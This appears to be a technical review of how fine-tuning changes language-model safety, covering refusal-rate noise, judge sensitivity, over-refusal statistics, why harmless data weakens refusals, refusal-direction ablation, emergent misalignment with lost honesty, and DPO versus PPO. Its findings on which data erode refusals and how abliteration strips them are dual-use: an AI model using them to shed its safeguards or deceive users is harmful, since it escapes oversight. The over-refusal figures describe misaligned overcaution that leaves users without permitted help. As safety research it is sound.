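Even one fixed set of weights doesn't have a single refusal rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four instruct models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. On average, the label varied between seeds for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

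Small rounding differences in the hardware can change a token even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove all chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave identical text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of the requests. Some of the instability also came from the judge, which occasionally labeled identical responses differently.

Many of these flips cancel out in an overall rate, so they matter less for a test with hundreds of requests than for one with a few dozen. They are also more common for some topics than others, so a test with many requests for copyrighted text will give noisier comparisons. In a closer look at Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of those requests were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm.

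The system prompt has a more systematic effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models 72 different system prompts. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, $d'$, from its general reluctance to refuse, $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a share to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28). A model that refuses more of everything has a lower $c$ but the same $d'$.

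System prompts changed $c$, the threshold for refusing, more than they changed $d'$, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. The average $c$ was 0.553 under prompts that told the model to answer helpfully and 0.302 under prompts that told it to refuse unsafe requests, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. Changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. The labels were rough (a human rater agreed with 69% of them in a small check), but labelling errors are unlikely to explain an effect with the same direction in every model.

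Han and Takahashi used the refusing kind of prompt throughout the 2026 audit. This is the right test for a company that plans to use the same prompt, but it has two problems as a measure of what fine-tuning did to the weights.

A shared system prompt can shrink the gap between two models without changing either model. Suppose two fine-tunes comply with 10% and 40% of harmful requests without a system prompt. If adding the prompt lowers $c$ by 0.5 in both and leaves $d'$ unchanged, they will comply with about 4% and 23%. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 19 because the safer model has little room left to improve.

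Because the audit used a system prompt, its scores also depend on how well each model follows such prompts, which fine-tuning can change. A model that has learned to ignore them will look less safe than one that still follows them, even if the two behave identically without a prompt. The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different models. In *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that use outside tools while under attack, a safety prompt made attacks less successful against seven of nine proprietary models but more successful against all four open ones. The gaps between models in the audit may therefore be smaller or larger than they would be without the prompt. Running every checkpoint with and without the prompt would show which.

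Fraser and colleagues list chat templates among the factors known to change safety scores. If a developer trained a model with one template and a tester uses another, the model may respond oddly for reasons unrelated to safety. Using each model's own template avoids this, but then the models no longer receive identical input. Templates also affect confidence, as a later section explains.

### The judge

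Most safety tests use another language model to judge the responses, and the judge's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm, on the same responses from six models. The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from simple rewording rather than from larger changes to the judge's procedure.

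Using one judge prompt for every model doesn't solve this, because the wording affects some models more than others. The rate for GPT-4.1 changed by only 2.1 points, so its gap with DeepSeek V3 ranged from 10 to 32 points depending on the wording. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every wording, but models in the middle of the ranking often changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so he or she couldn't tell which wording was most accurate.

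The choice of judge model also affects the results. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, two OpenAI models graded the same 190 responses. GPT-4o found compliance in 12.1% and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks judges against 6,442 human-verified labels, reports that they substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed, which suggests that the higher figures are often the wrong ones. Accuracy also varies by topic. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges recognise violent content better than unsafe financial advice.

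Measurement errors cancel out in a comparison of two models if they affect both equally, but fine-tuning can create errors that affect one model more than the other. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on science questions with one-letter answers. Its measured rate of harmful responses rose from 27% to 49%. But the model had also begun answering safety questions with single letters, which made it useless for open questions, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, marked many of these answers as unsafe. A majority vote among judges, as in the 2026 audit, reduces random errors but not errors that the judges share.

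The choice of test questions can also reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics and used the same judge to grade it on several sets of unsafe requests. The final model was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, but less safe on a set of requests chosen for their unambiguous harmful intent.

### How large a gap is large enough?

Suppose two community fine-tunes comply with 41% and 47% of harmful requests on the same test, with the same prompt and judge. Each is a single checkpoint, and nobody knows how either recipe would score on a rerun. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed and that their standard deviation between seeds is 2.5 points, the figure for the Llama model in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

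If the two recipes were equally safe on average, the gap between single runs would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 2.5$, or about 3.5 points, because both scores vary. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.96 times that only one time in 20:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2.5 \approx 6.9$$

The observed gap of 6 points is below the 6.9-point threshold, so it isn't good evidence that the recipes differ. That threshold is the most lenient one, because it treats the estimate of 2.5 as exact. An estimate from three runs could easily be too low, and allowing for that more than doubles the threshold.

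| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Two checkpoints, spread known exactly | 6.9 points |
| Two checkpoints, spread estimated from five runs | 9.8 points |
| Two checkpoints, spread estimated from three runs | 15.2 points |
| Safest and least safe of five checkpoints, spread known exactly | 9.6 points |

The last row is higher than the first because the extremes of a group are further apart than a typical pair, even when all five models come from the same recipe.

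These thresholds apply only roughly to the 2026 audit, because the spread behind them comes from different models and a different test. Five of the audit's Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes probably started from the instruct model. Of their ten pairs, only the four that include Vikhr-Instruct differ by more than 6.9 points on safety, and none differs by 15.2. Of the six pairs among the four Qwen fine-tunes, five differ by more than 6.9 points and three by more than 15.2. So the audit gives fairly good evidence that some of the Qwen recipes differ in safety, but much weaker evidence that the Llama ones do.

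More runs would make much smaller differences detectable. With five runs of each recipe and a known spread of 2.5 points, a gap of 3.1 points between the averages would be enough to distinguish the recipes. But community developers usually publish one checkpoint, and if they chose it as the best of several, it isn't a random sample of what its recipe produces.

The calculation also doesn't hold for recipes that sometimes fail. The RoBERTa-large recipe failed in 12 of 59 runs, so there is about a 32% chance that exactly one of two runs fails. Their scores would then typically be around 0.55 and 0.97, a gap of 42 points with the same recipe.

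## Why does training on harmless data change what a model refuses?

Harmless training data probably weaken refusal in two main ways. They make a model more inclined to answer any request, and they undo some of the developer's safety training. Even a small shift toward answering can be enough, because a refusal depends heavily on its first few words. The size of the change depends on the model, which harmless examples are used, and how far training moves the weights.

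### The original finding

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 100 harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca also weakened it. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues looked for the harmless examples responsible by ranking examples by how closely they resembled harmful training data. They found that the 100 highest-ranked examples weakened safety much more than their content suggested. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), who recount both studies in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, note that most of those 100 examples involved lists.

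Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for why training on harmless data, such as lists of holiday ideas, can change whether a model refuses requests about poison or hacking. More than one can be true.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction for several models tuned on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | New training wears away the developer's safety training | Each model drifts towards its own base model, and reminders of the safety training prevent this |
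| Learning | The new data teach a habit, such as always answering | All the models change in the same direction, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones |
| Shallow safety training | Refusal depends mostly on the first few words of an answer | Models lose refusals after very little training and regain them just as easily |
| Similarity | Data that resemble the safety data do more damage | The damage varies because the models had different safety data |

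### The same data on different models

Two 2026 studies each tuned several instruct models on the same harmless data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* used LoRA to train each model on programming, German-language summaries and science questions, in six orders. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly but updated all the weights. The studies used different tests, so the rates in the first three rows aren't comparable with those in the last four.

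| Training data | Model | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks in turn | Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| Three tasks in turn | Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% |
| Three tasks in turn | Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| 100 Alpaca examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| 100 Alpaca examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 100 Dolly examples | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| 100 Dolly examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3% | 73.6% |

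Every model complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning, but the size of the increase varied widely. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B both started with low rates of harmful compliance, yet the increase was four times as large in Llama. A low rate in the parent model is therefore a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning will weaken its refusals.

Extra safety training gave little protection either. Guo and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on 256 additional refusals, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it complied with 85.7% of harmful requests, more than the version without the extra training. A version trained on about 10,000 additional refusals complied with 59.6%.

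Alpaca did more damage than Dolly to Llama-3.1-8B but less to Qwen2.5-7B. The similarity explanation predicts this kind of reversal, but the differences are only 9 and 10 points and each figure averages two seeds, so the reversal could be due to chance.

The full-weight training on those 100 Alpaca examples was also rough enough to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same examples, harmful compliance was 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly below its starting level. With 5,000 examples, it was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Most community developers use LoRA, so a very small harmless dataset probably does less damage to a typical fine-tune than the table suggests.

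### Forgetting or a new habit?

Hsiung and colleagues built their own instruct models, so they knew exactly what safety training each one had, which makes their experiment a useful test of forgetting. They taught Llama-2 base models to chat, either with or without about 7,700 safe responses to harmful prompts, and then tuned both versions on Alpaca. In the 7B size, the share of harmful answers rose from 3% to 32% with safety training but fell from 63% to 55% without it. In the 13B size, it rose from 9% to 38% with safety training and fell from 71% to 50% without it.

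The same harmless data made the model with safety training more harmful and the other model less harmful, which brought the two closer together. Forgetting predicts this convergence, at least for the model with safety training. A habit of answering everything would not make the other model less harmful. However, that model also became worse at ordinary conversation (its score fell from 6.9 to 5.8 out of 10 in the 7B size), so it may just have given less useful answers to harmful requests.

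Reminding a model of its safety training while tuning it on harmless data also helps it keep refusing harmful requests, as the forgetting explanation predicts. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then tuned it on one of three harmless tasks. Harmful compliance reached 66.0% after maths problems, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. When tuning also trained the model to match its earlier responses to a few safety examples, the rate stayed below 1% on all three tasks. Another method used no safety examples and only penalised changes in the model's internal activity on the new data. It kept harmful compliance between 2% and 4%.

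The large difference between tasks is harder to explain by forgetting alone. The maths and film-review datasets each had 5,000 examples, but one did far more damage than the other. Task order matters too. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance to only 10.4% when they came first, but it averaged 47.7% when they came last. In all four runs that ended with programming, harmful compliance fell during that last stage, in one case from 72.9% to 57.9%. If the model were only forgetting, more training without safety examples should not reduce harmful compliance. The most recent task seems to shape how the model responds to everything, although a model just trained on programming may also be worse at giving harmful help.

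If the new data teach a habit of answering, models should also refuse fewer harmless requests, and they do. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama-3-8B's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 12.3% and Mistral's from 13.0% to 4.0%. For Llama, this was a real improvement alongside the damage. But over-refusal comes partly from safety training, so forgetting that training would cause the same drop.

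*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for learning. It found that a model can learn a habit of answering entirely from harmless requests and then carry it over to harmful ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, studied which way harmless training moves a model's weights. They made two versions of each of three instruct models, one with extra safety training and one trained on harmful data. They defined a "safe" and a "dangerous" direction by how each version's weights differed from the original's. When they then trained the original models on harmless data (Dolly or Alpaca), the weights moved steadily in the dangerous direction but hardly at all along the safe one. If harmless training reversed safety training, the weights should have moved backwards along the safe direction. This suggests that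 the models learned something new rather than lost their safety training, but the developer's original safety training may have moved the weights in a different direction from the researchers' extra round.

The weights moved gradually, but safety sometimes dropped suddenly. In Qwen3-8B, safety scores declined slowly for most of the distance the weights moved, then collapsed. A developer who tests a model halfway through training could therefore miss most of the damage.

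### The first few words

A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will probably go on to help. In 2025, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens. If so, further training needs to change only the first few tokens to change the whole answer.

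Suppose a model chooses between just two openings, one that refuses and one that answers. If $m$ is the refusing opening's score minus the answering opening's score, the probability of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

With scores of 8 for refusing and 5 for answering, $m$ is 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time. If training raises the answering score to 9 and leaves the refusing score at 8, $m$ is −1 and the model refuses only 27% of the time. The tendency to refuse is as strong as before, but the tendency to answer is now stronger.

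Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They converted the model's internal activity after each layer into scores for words that signal refusal or compliance. After the model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, its refusal score still rose through the layers when it read a harmful request, but its compliance score rose at an earlier layer and reached a higher value.

They also copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the tuned one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure, but the evidence is weak because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word. Copying it would restore the original behaviour wherever in the model the problem arose.

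Refusals were easy to restore, as the shallow explanation predicts. After training on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples returned harmful compliance to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Without any more training, starting each answer with an apology cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256.

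These repairs show that the model can still refuse, but not that it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An opening apology would probably make it decline many harmless requests too. Guo and colleagues checked that the ten-example repair left knowledge and reasoning mostly intact, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

### Which harmless examples do the damage?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave every example in Dolly and Alpaca a risk score, based on whether training on it would move the weights more in the dangerous direction than the safe one. They took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each. The table shows harmful compliance for the models trained on the riskiest and safest groups, as ranked by the better-performing version of the score.

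| Model | Dolly, riskiest | Dolly, safest | Alpaca, riskiest | Alpaca, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 2.6% | 50.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 4.7% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 0.4% | 30.0% | 0.2% |

These differences are far too large to be ordinary variation between seeds. Two developers could each take 1,000 examples from the same harmless dataset and end up with very different models, and readers couldn't tell why from a description such as "trained on Dolly".

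The scores partly carry over between models. Groups of examples that were rated riskier using Qwen3-8B also did more damage to Llama-3.1-8B. But after training on the group rated safest, Llama still complied with 28% of harmful requests, compared with at most 14% when the scores came from Llama itself. Some examples seem risky for most models, while the risk of others depends on the model.

Guo and colleagues got a less encouraging result from choosing safer data. They used two existing methods to find the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. After training on them, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 52.7% or 66.7% of harmful requests, depending on the method, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. The studies scored examples differently, but Guo and colleagues' harsher training probably also contributed to the weaker result. If training changes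 all the weights a lot, even the safest data may break refusal.

According to the similarity explanation, the change in what a model refuses depends on how similar the new data is to the original safety data. To test this, Hsiung and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on different sets of safety data, then on the same new task, either Alpaca or SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries). To choose the safety sets, they used the model's internal activity to measure how similar each safety example was to the task data, and kept the most similar examples, the least similar or a random selection.

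| Model and number of safety examples | New task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
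| 13B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

The models with the least similar safety data gave the fewest harmful answers in all eight rows, so similarity probably has some effect. The effect is small (3 to 10 points), and any one of these gaps could come from the random seed. Random selection did worst in three rows, which the explanation doesn't predict. Using all 7,700 safety examples helped the 7B model more than choosing 5,000 dissimilar ones. Community developers can't easily use the result, because the companies that make the best-known instruct models rarely publish their safety data.

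### Adding safety examples to the mixture

A developer can also put safety examples into the new training data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* added 500 such examples to each set of 5,000 task examples. Of these 500, 350 were refusals of harmful requests and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked harmful.

It compared two ways of using them. In the first, the model learned to imitate the written responses, as in ordinary SFT. In the second, it learned to keep its token scores close to its parent's on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

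| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Task data only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Plus imitation | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Plus matching the parent | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Plus both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Imitation almost eliminated harmful compliance, but it left both models refusing far more harmless requests than their parents did. On the harder OR-Bench requests, Mistral's over-refusal rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Matching the parent came much closer to restoring the original behaviour, including Mistral's compliance with about half of harmful requests. This method suits a developer who started from a model with good refusals, but it can't add refusals that the parent lacked.

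Scores on the new tasks were similar with every method, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the extra refusals. In two of the Mistral runs that used both methods, splitting the safety examples evenly between refusals and helpful answers cut over-refusal on the harder requests by 11 to 15 points, but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

The same share of safety examples can protect a model much more with one dataset than with another. Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples to each of two harmless datasets before tuning the 7B model that had full safety training. Harmful answers fell from 30% to 3% with the conversation summaries, but only from 32% to 22% with Alpaca. Developers can also repair a finished fine-tune by combining its weights with those of another model, as a later section explains.

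### When tuning makes a model refuse more

All four public fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B in the 2026 audit refused more harmless requests than their parent. Forgetting can't easily explain this, because drifting back towards a base model should not make a fine-tune refuse more.

At least the fine-tune on "sft-harm-data" probably learned to refuse from its training data, which appears to contain refusals. Data for calling software functions may have a similar effect, since it can include examples in which the model declines because no available function fits the request. A model could learn from these examples to decline ordinary questions too, which would explain the reluctance of the function-calling fine-tune, Qwen3-1.7B-FC.

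But a fine-tune's purpose alone doesn't predict how its refusals will change. Two function-calling fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B accepted harmless requests almost as often as their parent did. One reason is that the parent's acceptance rate was already low. Another may be that the fine-tunes' datasets contained fewer refusals.

### The refusal direction

If researchers could detect lost refusals inside a model, they wouldn't need to test it with thousands of requests. The refusal direction looked like a good candidate. To find it, they record the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it reads harmful and harmless requests. They average each group and subtract:

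$$\mathbf{r} = \text{average}(\text{harmful}) - \text{average}(\text{harmless})$$

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of each of 13 open models that controls refusal. Suppressing it nearly eliminated refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Abliteration uses the same idea to remove refusals from a model.

To see whether fine-tuning has moved the direction, researchers compare $\mathbf{r}$ in the parent with $\mathbf{r}'$ in the fine-tune:

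$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{r}'}{|\mathbf{r}|\,|\mathbf{r}'|}$$

A similarity of 1 means the two directions point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Han and Takahashi measured similarities from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama-3.2-1B lineage and from 0.71 to 0.98 in the Qwen3-1.7B lineage. The similarities had little relation to how much worse each model had become. Sushi-Coder was much less safe than its parent, although its direction had hardly moved. The comparison across models isn't a clean test of safety, however, because the measure of damage also included general ability and over-refusal.

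*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* compares fine-tuned versions of Mistral by their similarity to the parent model and how often they comply with harmful requests. The version trained on task data alone had a similarity of 0.74 and complied with 69.6% of harmful requests. The version that also imitated safety examples had a similarity of 0.72 but complied with 1.0%. A third version stayed closer to its parent, with a similarity of 0.98, but complied with 46.7%.

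Similarity measures how far the direction has turned, and safety training can turn it as much as harmless training does. It also misses changes in how the rest of the model uses the signal. In the Llama model tuned by Guo and colleagues, a refusal signal was still present, but a stronger signal overrode it. A fine-tune can also start refusing through a different mechanism. When the sequential study suppressed the direction in Llama models, the version that had matched its parent lost 71% of its refusals, but the version that had imitated safety examples lost only 6%.

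### Narrow training that makes a model broadly worse

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of its training data. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. These data aren't harmless, but insecure code can look harmless to a developer who doesn't notice the flaws.

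The damage can include dishonesty, even when the training data doesn't directly concern honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from zero to 40.7%. The model's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

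Narrow training doesn't always have this effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models generally showed more of it. Most community fine-tunes are much smaller than those two, so consistent cases are probably uncommon among them, though the 70B result shows that the effect isn't confined to the largest models.

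Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping the training early avoided both the misalignment and a loss of truthfulness in most cases, and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. But this remedy may be incomplete. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that early stopping removed the misalignment in one of those models but only suppressed its expression in another, and cites evidence that misbehaviour can return in particular contexts after other remedies.

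Part of a model's susceptibility seems to exist before narrow training begins. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. Even the base model's activity helped predict this. The same bad data could therefore affect two lineages differently for reasons that neither community developer controls.

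The usual misalignment rate shares the weaknesses of refusal tests, including sensitivity to the questions and the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, so a single misalignment score can't show whether a fine-tune has become less honest.

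## Does it matter whether a model is tuned with DPO or PPO?

The choice between DPO and PPO usually matters less than the preference data and the starting model. In the best controlled comparison, changing the dataset moved safety and truthfulness far more than switching between the two methods did. The method matters most when the data are poor or differ a lot from what the model would write itself. Few makers of community fine-tunes seem to use PPO, so the question rarely arises for their models.

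### How PPO works

Both methods start from preference pairs. A developer who uses PPO first trains a reward model to score the chosen answer in each pair above the rejected one. If the answers score 1.5 and 0.5, the reward model in effect predicts that people would prefer the chosen answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

The reward model then scores the language model's own answers, and training pursues this goal:

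$$\text{maximise the average of}\quad r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, called the reference model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and has become 148 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 and the net score is 1.5. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

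PPO is the rule for updating the language model's weights. A separate value model estimates the score an answer will get. PPO makes answers that score above the estimate more likely and those that score below it less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the probability of any token. The language model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

### How DPO works

DPO needs no reward model and no new answers. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, began with a formula for the model that would best achieve PPO's goal. Rearranged, the formula gives the score of any answer in terms of that ideal model, $\pi^*$:

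$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels out when a developer compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting the remaining term into the reward model's own training loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

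Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap in brackets, which compares how far each answer's probability has moved from its starting value.

Suppose that annotators chose the criticism over the praise for the earlier prompt about a weak poem. The table shows the loss at the start and in two possible later states, with $\beta = 0.1$.

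| State | Log-probability of criticism | Log-probability of praise | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Criticism rises, praise falls | −19 | −21 | 4 | 0.513 |
| Both fall, praise much further | −24 | −32 | 10 | 0.313 |

At the start, praise is about seven times as likely as criticism. In the middle row, criticism is the more likely answer, as the developer wanted. The bottom row has the lowest loss, but criticism is 55 times less likely there than at the start. Both answers have become less likely, so the model must be giving others that nobody rated.

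### Fresh answers and fixed answers

PPO would detect such a change, because the reward model scores whatever the language model currently writes, whereas DPO checks only the answers in the dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a model that has three possible answers. The reference model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The only preference pair favours the first answer over the second. A trained model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has a perfect DPO loss, because it never gives the rejected answer. PPO can't produce this model, because its penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

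Real language models give every answer some probability, so this is an extreme case. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO can also go wrong, because a reward model can overrate answers unlike those it was trained on, and PPO may then train the language model to produce them. Xu and colleagues prove that any solution PPO finds this way also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO can make the same mistake, along with some that PPO doesn't make.

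### The 2024 comparisons

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that in an early test on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO. Three studies in 2024 then compared the methods on safety or truthfulness.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model descended from Llama 2, and trained it with each method on the same labelled data from five preference datasets. The safety score averages a toxicity test and XSTest, and the truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Higher is better for both scores.

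| Preference data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.8 | 91.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

On average, PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness, but neither average is typical of the individual datasets. The safety advantage comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote for the better of two models' answers. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points less safe on average. Most of the truthfulness gap comes from Nectar, and on UltraFeedback PPO was more truthful than DPO.

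The dataset accounts for about 89% of the variation in safety among the ten trained models and 88% of the variation in truthfulness, while the choice between DPO and PPO accounts for 2% and 5%. The rest comes from chance or from datasets that suit one method better than the other. These shares depend on which datasets the researchers picked, and without Chatbot Arena, safety would hardly vary. The dataset also mattered when Ivison and colleagues used DPO on a larger collection of datasets, with safety ranging from 58.1 to 93.1 and truthfulness from 54.7 to 69.3.

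The lowest safety score also came from a 2024 release of Chatbot Arena votes. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a smaller effect in other models, where DPO on Chatbot Arena preferences cut refusals of harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The drop was 6.8 points if the model had seen safety-related text late in its original training. PPO seems to have limited the damage from these data in the 2024 test, but switching to almost any other dataset would have helped twice as much.

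"PPO" also covers many different recipes. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their work on an 8B Llama 3 model. DPO raised its truthfulness score from 59.2 to 71.4, while PPO raised it to 69.6, 72.8 or 62.4, depending on the size of the reward model and the prompts used in training. The run that scored 62.4 also scored about 20 points lower on reasoning than the run that scored 72.8, so something may have gone wrong in training.

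### When DPO falls far behind

Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap in safety, then closed most of it while still using DPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If either answer in a pair was unsafe, they marked the safer one as chosen. Otherwise they marked the more helpful one as chosen. Models not used in the training scored the results.

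| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca (starting model) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

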